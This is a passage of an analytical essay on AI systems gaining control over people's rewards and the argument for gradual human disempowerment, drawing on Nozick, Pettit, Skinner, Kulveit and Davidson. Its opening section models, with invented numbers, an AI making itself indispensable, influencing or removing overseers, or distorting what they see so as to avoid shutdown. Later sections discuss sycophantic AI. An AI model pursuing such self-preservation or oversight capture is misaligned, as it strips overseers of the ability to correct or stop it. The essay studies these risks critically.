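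Clark compares four things the AI could do: accept the risk, become indispensable, influence the overseers or remove them. Becoming indispensable amounts to increasing human dependence in Emerson's sense. Whether this is worth trying depends on

(chance of success × gain) − cost of trying − (chance of provoking an intervention × extra loss).

Suppose the AI has an even chance of making itself so useful that v falls from 10 to 2 per cent. It would gain 4.8 if it succeeded, and would lose 0.5 by trying. If it provoked the overseers into intervening, it would lose 80, which is 74 more than the 6 it already expects to lose. With a 5 per cent chance of provoking them, the attempt is worth 2.4 − 0.5 − 3.7 = −1.8, so the AI does better to leave v at 10 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance, the attempt is worth about +1.2. Overseers would probably react strongly to an AI that tampered with its off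 switch, but few would object to one that was becoming more useful.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The argument also assumes that the AI sees no value in being corrected. An AI that is unsure what people want, or that expects its overseers to catch its mistakes, could achieve more with oversight than without it. Clark accepts this and says researchers disagree about how many AI systems would fit the assumption. An AI whose goal included people having control over how they are governed would also have a reason not to manipulate its overseers.

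An AI that has this incentive may not act on it, and it is an open question whether current systems treat being shut down as a loss. The incentive also weakens as interventions become rarer. In the example, once v falls below about 1.7 per cent, the AI has too little left to gain to justify another attempt.

Overseers who rarely intervene aren't necessarily under an AI's control. Clark distinguishes trust, where overseers can see what the AI is doing and could stop it but choose not to, from capture, where the AI has distorted what they see or limited what they can do. In either case, overseers could go five years without intervening. To tell which it was, an investigator would have to find out whether the overseers had been getting accurate information and what would have happened if they had tried to switch the AI off.

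## Influence, coercion and domination: when an incentive takes away freedom

The lamp maker depended on whoever ran the craft fair before she depended on an online marketplace. Every society steers people with pay, praise, fines and exclusion, so giving an AI control of these might change only who controls them. Philosophers have proposed several tests for when influence takes away freedom, and these tests give different answers about AI.

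### Threats and offers

Most modern discussion of coercion starts from a 1969 article by the philosopher Robert Nozick, which distinguishes threats from offers. As Kiener explains in the encyclopedia entry *Coercion*, a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they don't comply, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they do. On Nozick's account, threats can coerce people but offers can't.

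Both definitions need a point of comparison, which Nozick called the baseline: either what would normally happen or what morally ought to happen. In his example, an owner who beats his slave every morning says that he won't do it tomorrow if the slave performs some task today. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, so this is a threat.

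*Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* recounts Nozick's case of a drug dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20, but now will do so only if the addict also performs an unpleasant task. The dealer has no duty to sell drugs, but the addict prefers the normal course of events, in which $20 is enough, so the new condition also counts as a threat.

An AI could get into the dealer's position just by paying people regularly. Take the driver who values a short trip at 10 and a long one at 6. If a company that has never paid bonuses offers her 5 for the long trip, that trip is now worth 11 to her, so she takes it and gains 1. Now suppose the company has paid 5 on every trip for years, so she is used to getting 15 from a short one. It then announces that only long trips will earn the bonus. She again chooses between 10 for the short trip and 11 for the long one, and takes the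 long one, but she has lost 4. The new reward schedule is the same in both cases, and only her history makes the first an offer and the second a threat.

According to *Coercion* (2026), a teaching handout, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that a merchant who raises his prices also leaves customers worse off than before, but is only making a poorer offer. The objection seems right for a baker with competitors nearby but less convincing for the addict's dealer, probably because the addict can't go elsewhere.

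American judges have struggled with the same problem. In the 1930s the government paid farmers to grow less, and the Supreme Court held that the power to give or withhold unlimited benefits is "the power to coerce or destroy". Skinner (1971) recounts in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* that the court later decided that treating temptation as coercion would plunge the law into "endless difficulties".

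### Offers that are hard to refuse

Some philosophers think that offers can coerce too. Zimmerman (1981) argued in *Coercive Wage Offers* that an employer coerces a worker by offering her a badly paid job while preventing her from finding another. In an example that Kiener describes, a millionaire offers to pay for the treatment that would save a poor woman's child, but only if she sleeps with him. Joel Feinberg considered this offer coercive even though the millionaire did nothing to cause her situation.

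In *Ethics and Incentives* (2006), the political theorist Ruth Grant points out that incentives look harmless as a kind of trade, but more suspect as a way for some people to get others to do what they want. She judges them not only by whether people accept them voluntarily, but also by their purpose and their effect on the character of everyone involved. A school that pays children to read has a good purpose, and the children are happy to take the money, but they may learn that reading is something people do only for pay. In her book *Strings Attached* (2011), Grant asks whether constant incentives undermine active, autonomous citizenship, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *An Interview with Ruth Grant*.

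### Influence that goes around reason

A person can also lose control of a choice without receiving a threat or a bad offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists tactics such as nagging someone, frightening her about one of her options, or making her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on the manipulator's. Philosophers disagree about what these tactics have in common. Some say manipulation bypasses a person's reason, others that it tricks her into a mistake, and others that it puts pressure on her.

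By the first two standards, most pay isn't manipulative. A £5 bonus gives someone a reason to work late, and she can weigh it against dinner with her family. The algorithm RaCaS, by contrast, placed rewards where players were unlikely to look, which gave them a false impression of how rewarding the neglected option was.

The trickery account doesn't fit software well. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes the manipulator as trying to make someone violate what the manipulator takes to be the norms for belief, desire or emotion. The people who designed RaCaS may have had a view about what players ought to believe, but a program that found the same trick by trial and error might have no such view. Without one, it wouldn't count as manipulating anyone on this account, even though its victims would lose just as much. An account based on bypassing reason handles the case better because it depends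 on what happens to the person.

### Power that nobody has used

The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks people can be unfree even if nobody has threatened, pressured or fooled them. He is a prominent defender of republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, understands liberty as non-domination, or independence from arbitrary power. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes all day, but only because his master lets him. Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) gives the modern example of a welfare claimant who depends on a counter clerk's whim for her children's meal vouchers. She is unfree even if the clerk always hands them over.

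For Pettit, fate control over somebody's livelihood can be enough for domination, even if the controller never attaches a condition. Power stops being domination only if something outside the powerful party controls how that party uses it. The master's good character isn't an outside control, since he could change his mind.

### Skinner and countercontrol

B. F. Skinner argues in *The Question of Control*, a chapter of *About Behaviorism* (1974), that people cannot be free of control, because genes and environment control everyone's behaviour all the time. They can only exchange one set of controls for another. In his view, what matters is countercontrol, meaning the ways people can reward, punish or restrain those who control them. For example, citizens can vote a government out, and workers can strike or resign.

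Skinner's main evidence is that people have often mistreated small children, the old, prisoners, and people with psychosis or intellectual disabilities. He thinks this happens because these groups can do very little in return, not because those who look after them lack compassion, which is the usual explanation. He says that little changes until someone outside intervenes. He offers no figures, and plenty of parents treat babies well without fearing them. Skinner allows for this by suggesting that parental care may be partly inherited. An AI would not have inherited that tendency, though its makers might train it to have one.

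He also noticed that rewards provoke much less resistance than punishments. Voters may throw out a government that raises taxes, but if it raises the same money with a lottery, people buy tickets and feel free. The comparison isn't exact, because nobody has to buy a ticket, but the weaker resistance to rewards explains why he worried most about "a system of slavery so well designed that it does not breed revolt".

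In *The Case Against B.F. Skinner*, Chomsky (1971) replied that Skinner had no scientific evidence for his claims about human behaviour, and that his account of persuasion made no sense. Skinner treated persuasion as a weak form of control that works by pointing to pleasant consequences. If that were all it did, Chomsky wrote, an argument would be just as persuasive with its steps in random order. An AI system that changes people's minds with good arguments leaves them able to check the reasoning, whereas one that rewards them for agreeing doesn't.

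Chomsky also insisted that rewards restrict freedom. He imagined universities that promote only academics who say what the authorities approve of, and never punish the rest. He argued that, by Skinner's principles, nobody could object. This is a little unfair to Skinner, who warned repeatedly about rewards that harm people later. But academics who conform might have comfortable careers and never suffer for it, so that warning doesn't cover them. Skinner's idea of countercontrol applies better, because it concerns whether the academics can do anything about the promotion rule.

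Skinner's remedy, quoted in Time's *Skinner's Utopia*, was "making the controller a member of the group he controls". For example, a minister who will one day draw a state pension has some reason to keep pensions fair. Software doesn't live on the payments it makes, so the remedy could apply only to the people behind it. Those being controlled can still have influence in other ways. In a passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Beyond Freedom and Dignity. Chapter 8* (2022), Skinner says that the pigeon in an experiment also exerts control over the scientist. Chatbot users who press thumbs-up and thumbs-down have some similar influence over the chatbot, at least while developers train on their ratings.

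### Three imaginary paymasters

Three invented cases show where the tests give different results. In the first, an AI pays everyone a generous income and asks for nothing. In the second, an AI pays people only for acts they already think are good. In the third, a thousand small AI systems pay people for various things, and none provides more than a tiny part of anyone's income.

| | Generous AI | AI that pays for good acts | Thousand small paymasters |
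|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick: does it make threats? | No, until it attaches a condition | No | Hardly, since losing one costs little |
| Grant: are purpose, voluntariness and character all right? | Mostly, if the purpose is good | Character is at risk | Character is at risk if people do everything for pay |
| Does it bypass reason or trick people? | No | No, if it is open about what it pays for | Any of them might |
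| Pettit: does it dominate? | Yes, if nobody can control it | Yes, if people depend on the pay and can't control it | No, if they are truly separate |

The generous AI is the hardest case for Pettit, because its money protects people from everyone else. A woman with £2,000 a month that nobody can make conditional could leave a bullying employer or a violent partner. But if the AI can add conditions, she has exchanged several people who each had some power over her for one system with a great deal of power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* quotes John Locke, who wrote that someone exposed to the arbitrary power of one man who commands a hundred thousand is much worse off than someone exposed to that of a hundred thousand separate men. Pettit need not object to the income itself. If an elected parliament sets it and the AI only sends the money, the claimants have some control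 over it, and his complaint is much weaker.

An AI that pays for good acts looks better than it is, because by choosing which good acts to pay for, it can greatly change what people do without asking them to do anything they disapprove of. Suppose that a retired man has one free evening a week. He could go to a council meeting, which he values at 8 points, or visit a lonely neighbour, which he values at 6, and he thinks both are good things to do. The AI offers him a payment worth 3 points for the visit and nothing for the meeting. The visit is now worth 9 points to him, so he chooses it. He approves of what he does, and nobody has threatened or deceived him. But if the AI makes the same offer to everyone in town, residents may soon stop attending council meetings.

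Only Grant's question about character and Pettit's about power raise any concern here. Grant's concern is that the man might end up visiting his neighbour only for the money. Deci and colleagues' findings about what people do once rewards stop give this some support.

With a thousand small paymasters, the manipulation test and Pettit's test can each give the opposite result to the one they gave for the generous AI. Each paymaster might use hidden schedules like those of RaCaS to keep people working for it. That would be manipulative, but no paymaster would dominate anyone, because people could do without any one of them.

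This depends on how separate the paymasters are. Suppose a person can apply to ten of them, and each turns down half of all applicants. If they decide independently, all ten will refuse about one applicant in a thousand (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001). If they use the same model and data, all ten will refuse the same half of applicants. John Stuart Mill made a similar point about public opinion, which he wrote can be as effective as law against anyone who depends on other people's goodwill, because shutting someone out of earning a living is as bad as locking them up. Nobody has to organise the exclusion, and each employer who turns the person away may have only a small part in it.

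### A fair machine or a moody boss

The best argument for giving AI control over rewards is that it may leave people freer than human bosses do. Consider a worker whose boss approves 70 per cent of her leave requests, depending on his mood. Software replaces him and approves every request made at least two weeks ahead, and no others. Suppose only 60 per cent of her usual requests meet that rule. She may still be freer, because she can book a train as soon as she knows the date and no longer has to please her boss. Republican theorists should especially welcome the second change, since they have long complained that dependence teaches people to flatter.

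The argument holds only if she knows the rule. Uber's pay in the UK followed a regular pattern after 2023, but drivers couldn't see the formula, so its regularity was of little use to them.

Pettit could answer that a predictable master is still a master, and that the staff's freedom depends on who can change the two-week rule. If the rule is in an agreement that the staff negotiated and can enforce, the software probably frees them from the boss's whims without subjecting them to anything worse. If the owner can change it overnight, they still have a master, though a more consistent one. If the AI can change it and nobody can overrule the AI, then it dominates them, however fair it has been so far. Training an AI to be fair doesn't meet Pettit's objection, because the staff would still be relying on the AI's own character, as they would with the kind master.

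This may seem too strict, because almost any arrangement could change. A strong neighbour could attack at any time, but few people would say that he dominates the street. Pettit therefore needs a way to exclude remote possibilities. But changes in software are often not remote. Andon Market has run on several different models under the name Luna, and an employee who had learned what one model would allow had no guarantee that the next would allow the same things.

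The defenders of the fair machine have a good point about whims, and their case is strong when people know the rule they live under and have some control over changes to it. Without that control, the worker is better off than she was under her boss, but only while the rule lasts.

### When nobody is in charge

Power over rewards could lie with humans acting through AI, with an AI that has its own goals, or with an institution that nobody steers. The tests apply fairly well to the first two, but they could all fail to cover the third. Kiener notes that almost all theorists assume coercion requires a person or a group. Grant asks about purpose, which such an institution may no longer have. A trick usually requires someone trying to deceive, and Pettit defines domination as subjection to another's will.

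One response is to accept this result. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argues that a worker who must either take an unpleasant job or starve still takes the job voluntarily if everyone who narrowed his options acted within their rights. By the same reasoning, a person turned down by ten badly designed programs is unlucky but no less free.

Other philosophers put more weight on the person's situation. Kiener reports Michael Garnett's distinction between the complaint that coercion wrongs someone and the complaint that it leaves someone with so few options that they must accept terrible offers. Having so few options is bad for the person whether or not anyone is to blame. Republican philosophers have a related idea, structural domination, which is one of the themes of McBride's *Freedom as non-domination*. On one common understanding, it occurs when laws and institutions leave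 people open to abuse, even if no single person intends it.

The second kind of complaint fits an unsteered institution better. People who lose their income under a rule that nobody wants are in as much trouble as people who lose it to a tyrant. In one way they are worse off, because a tyrant can give in to a strike, while an unsteered institution may have nobody with the authority to do so. Someone who learns to operate the institution could also use it to dominate its subjects, and a stolen password may be all they need to take control.

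Skinner's idea of countercontrol still applies in this case, even if no one has bad intentions, because applying it only requires finding out whether anything people do can change how they get their rewards.

Combined with Pettit's concern about unused power, this gives a notion of disempowerment that covers all these cases. People are disempowered to the extent that they depend on rewards they can't get elsewhere, the terms can change without their agreement, and they have no effective way to contest the terms, change them or leave. This can happen without threats, lies or bad intentions, and it can happen to people who are rich and content. Some of them might reasonably think the rewards are worth the loss of power, so disempowered people aren't necessarily worse off overall.

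On this view, a change of paymaster takes away people's freedom if they have less power over the new paymaster than they had over the old one. The hundred sellers at the craft fair could complain to the organisers in person, and if half of them stayed away, the organisers lost half their fees. If losing the same fifty sellers would barely affect the marketplace's AI, the sellers have lost power even if it charges them less.

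## The argument that dependence ends in permanent loss of control

The lamp sellers could win back some of their power by rebuilding their websites or starting another craft fair. Humanity would lose control permanently only if people everywhere kept losing power and then had no way to recover it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues make the fullest case that this could happen. Restated in terms of rewards and punishments, the argument has six premises:

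1. Institutions serve people partly because people can reward and punish them by working, spending, paying taxes, voting and refusing to cooperate.
2. AI makes people's contributions replaceable.
3. People's power to reward and punish institutions therefore weakens, while the power to reward and punish people through AI grows.
4. Competition penalises anyone who holds back.
5. Losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state make each other worse.
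6. After some point, people can no longer reverse the process.

| Premise | In Kulveit and colleagues? | What a focus on rewards adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Institutions serve people with leverage | Yes. People steer institutions by voting and buying, and because institutions need their work and thought | It treats work, taxes and obedience as rewards that people can withhold |
| 2. AI can replace people | Yes | Nothing |
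| 3. Leverage shifts | Mostly the loss of human leverage, though they also expect states to gain influence over culture and behaviour | The ways AI can steer people, such as by setting pay or stopping benefits |
| 4. Competition | Yes | Nothing |
| 5. Losses reinforce each other | Yes | Nothing |
| 6. No way back | Yes | A reason for it, which is that people who switched the AI off would lose income they live on |

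Earlier writers made parts of this argument. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote that AI would get better at delivering what people can measure than what they want. For example, a police force might use it to reduce reported crime without preventing more crime. He expected human reasoning to slowly lose its influence over society's direction. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Andrew Critch imagined companies with automated management that trade mostly with each other and gradually use up resources people need to live, although no single AI intends this. Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competing companies and armies will keep choosing the most competitive AI systems, which will often be selfish or deceptive. Kulveit and colleagues focus more on why institutions have treated people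 reasonably well so far.

### Premise 1: institutions serve people who have leverage

Leverage can't fully explain why people are cared for, because rich democracies look after many who will never work again, such as pensioners with dementia. But those pensioners have children who vote, and most taxpayers expect to be old one day. Skinner's examples of mistreated groups suggest that people can be mistreated when nobody with influence has such reasons to protect them.

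In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the whole argument but thinks ordinary people already have little say. He doubts that governments listen to citizens mainly because citizens pay taxes. He thinks it matters more that people can rebel or stop working, which even dictators have to worry about.

Oil-rich countries offer a partial test, because their governments can fund themselves without taxing most of their citizens. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine expect AI to have a similar effect, which they call the "intelligence curse". They argue that a government or company that earns its money from AI gets little back from paying for schools, wages or welfare, so it will lose interest in funding them. They think the effect would be stronger than with oil, since AI doesn't run out and could replace the soldiers and clerks an oil state still needs.

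*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI by the token (the small unit of text companies usually charge by), makes the same comparison but overstates it by listing Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty. That isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman.

The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. From 1995 to 2014, both countries earned just over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog think that rulers share oil money when they fear a revolt. If so, people's leverage over rulers matters a great deal, but it can come from the threat of rebellion as well as from work and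 taxes.

Researchers also disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Earlier studies had mostly compared oil states with other countries, which may differ in many ways besides oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, instead used data going back to 1800 to track how each country changed as it came to depend more or less on its resources. In their 2008 draft, they report that dependence on oil and minerals was not associated with weaker democracy or less complete transitions to it.

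Andersen and Ross reexamined the same data and accept that there may have been no resource curse before the 1970s, but they find a pronounced one since about 1980. They attribute this to governments in developing countries taking over, during the 1970s, oil income that foreign companies had been keeping. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) concludes that there is robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer.

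This evidence supports a narrower claim than the intelligence curse. It suggests that money from AI could help existing dictators stay in power, but it is much less informative about established democracies. Norway was a stable democracy with an effective civil service before it found oil, and it has remained one.

If Andersen and Ross are right, it also matters who gets the money. AI companies currently keep most of the income from AI, as foreign oil companies kept most of the income from oil before the 1970s. A government that taxed AI companies heavily to support its citizens would become more like a modern oil state, because it would depend on the companies instead of its citizens' work. *Position* recommends passing such a tax early, while governments still have a reason to look after people. The tax could secure people's income, but it wouldn't restore the leverage they had as taxpayers.

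### Premise 2: AI can replace what people contribute

AI's ability to do paid work has improved quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects to a standard that evaluators consider at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 per cent.

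But most people still have jobs. US unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, although hiring had stalled (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, December 2026).

These facts are compatible because the index covers projects that someone can do on a computer and hand over when finished, while most jobs also involve meetings, physical tasks or responsibility for what happens next. Employers also take time to reorganise. So AI can already do much of some kinds of work, but it hasn't yet made workers in general dispensable.

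According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), many economists expect AI to affect jobs much as earlier technologies did, while many AI researchers think that an AI capable of most mental work could replace people rapidly. *Embodied AI* (2025) notes that automation has usually moved people into work where they still had an advantage, but that sufficiently capable robots might do all physical labour. Employers would then rely less on workers and attend less to their needs.

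New kinds of human work may well appear, but they might not pay enough to live on. Suppose AI can do a week of any office job for £20. People could still find office work, since there may always be more to do, but no employer would pay them much more than £20 a week for it. Wages would fall less in work that customers want a human to do, such as teaching small children or playing professional football. Drago and Laine reply that even if parents prefer a human teacher, someone still has to want to fund the school.

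Even well-paid human work might not give people much leverage. If most people earned their living as tennis coaches and tour guides, their government could easily ignore a strike.

### Premise 3: leverage shifts from people to those who control AI

The argument depends most on the premise that people lose their leverage when they are no longer needed for work. If they kept it, replacing them would matter much less, and there would be no great loss for competition to worsen or for anyone to reverse.

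Suppose that a country produces £20 billion of goods and services a week. Its workers call a general strike to demand something that would cost the government and employers £24 billion once. Assume that whatever labour doesn't supply carries on during the strike. Here is what the strike costs if labour supplies 60 per cent of output, which is roughly its share of income in many rich countries, and if it supplies only 5 per cent:

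| | Labour supplies 60% | Labour supplies 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Output lost each week | £12 billion | £1 billion |
| Output lost in six weeks | £72 billion | £6 billion |
| Weeks until losses reach £24 billion | 2 | 24 |

If the strikers have savings for six weeks, they can probably win in the first case, because after two weeks it becomes cheaper for the other side to give in than to hold out. In the second case, they run out of money after doing a quarter of the damage needed to win.

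The share of output is only a rough guide to leverage. A general strike today would stop far more than 60 per cent of production, since most machines need operators. In the automated economy, the workers who produce the remaining 5 per cent might include the only people able to repair power stations, and a few thousand of them could stop all production. In Emerson's terms, their leverage depends on whether employers have an alternative. That leverage also gives employers a strong reason to automate the repair crews' jobs next.

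Strikers' incomes would also change. A household that lives on £500 a week might get £450 of it from wages today, so a strike costs it £450 a week. In the automated economy, perhaps £40 is wages and £460 is a public payment that an AI system administers. If nobody can attach conditions to the payment, a strike costs the household only £40 a week, and it could hold out for the full 24 weeks at a cost of £960. But if the government can suspend payments to strikers, the household loses all £500 a week, and software could identify strikers and stop their payments the same day.

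A guaranteed income could make people bolder, even though their strikes would do less harm. Whether power over people grows, as the second half of the premise claims, depends on who can change the conditions. Robodebt shows how far a government can go with a simple program, but lawyers, tribunals and staff objected to it.

The best objection to this premise is probably that votes don't depend on work. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a type of company for AI agents, argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. It concludes that protection against most kinds of disempowerment has to be political.

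However, an election changes a government only if officials, police and soldiers carry out the result. Today, a president who lost and refused to leave would need many people to cooperate, and some would refuse. If AI systems did those people's jobs, the outcome would depend on whose orders the systems followed. People could keep the formal authority to choose their government but lose much of their actual control over it.

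Jan Kulveit gives the example of the British king. Officials still collect taxes in his name, although he no longer decides how the government spends them. But before kings lost that power, Parliament's supporters fought a civil war against Charles I and beheaded him, and a revolution removed his son James II from the throne. The example is good evidence that formal authority can outlast real authority, but weaker evidence that people give up real authority without a fight.

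### Would humans still own everything?

People might also keep their influence by owning the AI. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, points out that if AI systems don't earn wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if the systems did earn wages, companies could make more copies of them until competition pushed wages down to the cost of running the systems. Governments could also tax the systems' earnings and give the money to people.

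Davidson accepts that this income would be very unequal. In a hypothetical economy of 100 people with a total income of 100, labour earns 60, shared equally among all 100, and ten people own all the capital, which earns 40. The 90 people without capital get 54 between them, and the ten owners get 46. If labour's share falls to 5, the 90 get 4.5 and the owners get 95.5. Humans still receive all the income, but most of them have lost more than nine-tenths of theirs. Even if the economy then grew tenfold, the 90 would have 45, less than the 54 they started with.

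Ownership may also be less secure than it looks, because property rights depend on a state that enforces them. Someone who loses her savings today can keep working, but someone who lived entirely on investments would have nothing to fall back on. Davidson replies that property already depends completely on the state. That is true, but losing it would do much more harm to people who had no other income.

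Another doubt is whether people who own AI systems would still control them. According to Mowshowitz, the economist Tyler Cowen responded to Kulveit and colleagues as if humans would own, and therefore control, every AI. Mowshowitz thinks Kulveit and colleagues' argument needs the extra premise that many owners will let their AI systems act without supervision because checking slows them down. Kulveit and colleagues don't state this premise explicitly. The premise is plausible for small investors, who seldom know what the companies they hold shares in are doing, but a person who owned most of an AI company would have the means and a strong reason to monitor it.

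For that reason, Davidson thinks the more likely outcome is that a few humans end up with nearly all the power. He asks how the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies, a few dozen people in all, could lose control of systems that did what they wanted. His objection changes the argument's conclusion, but doesn't make it much less alarming for the other eight billion people. Most people would be under the control of other humans who use AI, and those rulers would be identifiable people with rivals and heirs.

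### Would honest AI advisers prevent it?

If developers solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably do what their developers or users want, leaders could ask these systems whether humans were losing control. Davidson expects truthful assistants to warn leaders in time. He guesses that, even allowing for competition, a future in which every human loses power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He wrote his notes after a couple of days with the paper and calls them very rough, so the estimate is only a rough guide to his view.

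One difficulty is whom the AI would be aligned to. A system that serves a ministry might protect the ministry's budget and procedures, even against the minister's wishes. Kulveit thinks large organisations already work this way, and that the people nominally in charge often serve the organisation more than it serves them. Davidson asks why a minister who saw this happening wouldn't change the system's goals. The minister might not be able to if many other officials relied on the system as it was.

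People may also reject good advice because they would rather hear something else. Davidson tried to build the strongest version of the argument and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, about 20 leading companies compete for customers. People increasingly choose AI systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks, and they treat warnings from others as attacks on their status. A minority keeps using truthful systems, but its share of the world's wealth shrinks. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which people preferred chatbots that agreed with them, give the first step some support, but the later steps are guesses.

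Leaders might even understand the warning and go ahead anyway. For example, a ruler could accept a bargain in which he stays rich and powerful for life and an AI system controls everything after he dies. The system would have told him the truth and done exactly what he asked.

### Premise 4: competition penalises whoever holds back

The pressure on an insurer to automate its claims could also act on countries. The change might begin long before AI systems work on their own. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete first against teams of humans and AI assistants. If such a team works faster because its human members accept whatever the assistant suggests, it could beat more careful people. Its work would then increasingly reflect values that nobody on the team had chosen, even though every job would still have a person in it.

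Competition isn't always strong enough to force people to do things they would regret. A law requiring every insurer to keep human reviewers removes most of the competitive disadvantage of having them. Countries have no government above them, but Davidson thinks they could cooperate because they deal with each other repeatedly and only a few of them lead in AI.

Take two countries that each keep humans in charge of their most important decisions, and each gain 3 points a year while both do so. If one hands those decisions to AI, it gains 5 in the first year. The other then does the same, and from then on each gains only 1. Let d be how much next year counts compared with this year. Holding back is worth

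3 ÷ (1 − d),

and breaking away is worth

5 + d ÷ (1 − d).

Holding back is better whenever d is above 0.5, so two reasonably patient governments could keep the agreement. If one government takes two years to notice that the other has broken it, d has to be above about 0.71. If breaking the agreement gives a country a lead of 5 points a year that its rival can never close, no amount of patience makes holding back worthwhile.

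Whether competition forces a loss of control depends largely on how quickly countries can detect cheating on agreements and how long a lead in AI lasts. Kulveit and colleagues are right that competitive pressure exists, but they don't show that it is too strong for agreements and laws to contain.

### Premise 5: losses reinforce each other

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing people to spend some of the money on influencing laws and public opinion. Those changes would make it easier to replace more people, and the cycle would repeat. For instance, companies might persuade voters that laws protecting workers are backward before a country tries to pass them.

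How far this goes depends on how much each loss adds to the next. Suppose people begin with 100 points of influence and lose 10 because of automation. Each loss then causes another that is k times as large. If k is below 1, the total loss is

10 + 10k + 10k² + … = 10 ÷ (1 − k).

| Effect of each loss on the next (k) | Total loss |
|---|---|
| −0.5 (people fight back) | 6.7 |
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
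| 0.8 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 100 |

With k at 0.5, the losses reinforce each other, but people keep 80 points. They lose everything only if k is 0.9 or more. Nobody has measured anything like k for real societies, so Kulveit and colleagues' examples of one loss leading to another can't show that the process would continue until people lose everything.

Davidson also wonders why the economy, culture and the state shouldn't reinforce each other in people's favour, since they start out serving people fairly well. Citizens with money and votes could demand AI systems that look after their interests, and those systems could help them keep both.

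Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes things worse and portray people as onlookers. Disruptive technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička thinks skilled professionals who lose work to AI may organise better than earlier workers did.

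These examples partly support Kulveit and colleagues. The textile workers lost, and Jedlička himself says such uprisings often had only a short-lived direct effect. The writers won limits on AI, but the studios still needed them to write. Resistance is most likely to work while people still have something to withhold, so a backlash could keep k low if it comes early but might do little if it comes late.

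Jedlička also doubts that every country would follow the same path. He thinks the European Union's protections for workers might soften the effects of job losses, while the Chinese Communist Party could keep tighter control over how companies use AI. If even one large country kept people in charge and did well, others could copy it. Competition might hurt that country, but only if it fell far enough behind for the difference to matter.

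### Premise 6: people can't reverse the process

This premise has the least support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that disempowerment is permanent only if people lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of getting it back. Dependence doesn't necessarily lead to either. The ministry that had let its caseworkers go couldn't switch off its software the next morning, but it might train new staff over ten years if people there still wanted to and had the money.

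Mowshowitz separates the point of no return from the harm that follows. He quotes an estimate by the AI researcher davidad that an irrecoverable loss of control was one to five years away, but human extinction 10 to 20, because robots are hard to build. If the estimate is right, people could lose control for good while life still looked normal. Mowshowitz made these comments in early 2025 and thought the point of no return might already have passed. It is hard to see what evidence could confirm or refute that, which is a reason to treat such dates with caution.

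People have regained power many times in history, but if the argument is right, these cases are an unreliable guide because rulers still needed those people's cooperation. Polish shipyard workers went on strike in 1980 and got their communist government to recognise an independent trade union. The government suppressed the union the next year, but it still needed Polish workers, and by 1989 it was negotiating with the union again. A government with automated shipyards and an automated police force might never have to negotiate. Nobody knows whether people without that kind of leverage could recover power, because no large society has been in that position.

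Voters could act before they lose their leverage. Davidson thinks a gradual process, unlike a sudden takeover, gives people time to understand the problem and respond. The idea has already reached the general public through CBS News, which covered it in October 2026 in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. US unemployment is 4.0 per cent, so American workers are much closer to the first column of the strike table than to the second. But people have the most leverage when they have suffered the least harm, so they may not yet see a reason to use it. Mowshowitz is more pessimistic because he thinks stopping companies from using advanced AI would be even harder than stopping them from developing it.

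Some people would not want to reverse the process. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake to refuse to hand decisions to AI that was well aligned and more competent than people. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes meeting someone at a large AI company who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo reports that many people in San Francisco see such a handover as one of the better possibilities. She asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, and when most of humanity would get to consent. People would have to judge the AI's benevolence correctly before a permanent handover, because they couldn't remove it if they later found they were wrong.

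## Ways to keep humans in charge of rewards and punishments

People can still undo most of the decisions that software makes about them today, though a permanent handover to AI would be irreversible. Most proposed remedies try to preserve that ability. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Each existing law or proposal works against only some of the six premises in the argument.

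| What it protects | Main remedies | Premises it would weaken |
|---|---|---|
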